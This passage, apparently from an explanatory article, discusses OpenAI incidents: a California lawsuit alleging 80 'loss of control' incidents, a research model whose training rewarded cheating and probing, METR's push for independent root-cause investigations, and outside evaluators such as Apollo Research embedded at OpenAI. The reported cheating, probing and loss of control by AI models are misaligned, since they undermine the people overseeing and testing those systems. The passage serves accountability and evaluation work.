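The cases also became public because something had gone wrong, or because a company chose to announce a precaution. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court accepts that number, we cannot use it to estimate how likely the next incident is without a count of similar runs in which nothing happened. OpenAI searched millions of past runs after the July attack. A company that searches that hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a short list may only mean that nobody looked.

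A timeline of events also cannot establish why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI found that cheating and probing became more common during the research model's training, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them. METR wants outside researchers to be able to test such an explanation properly by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that removing parts of the training data and observing the effect would help.

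OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organizations, including METR, study its models and safeguards from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will also examine ordinary training and internal use, which could begin to supply the missing information about runs where nothing went wrong.
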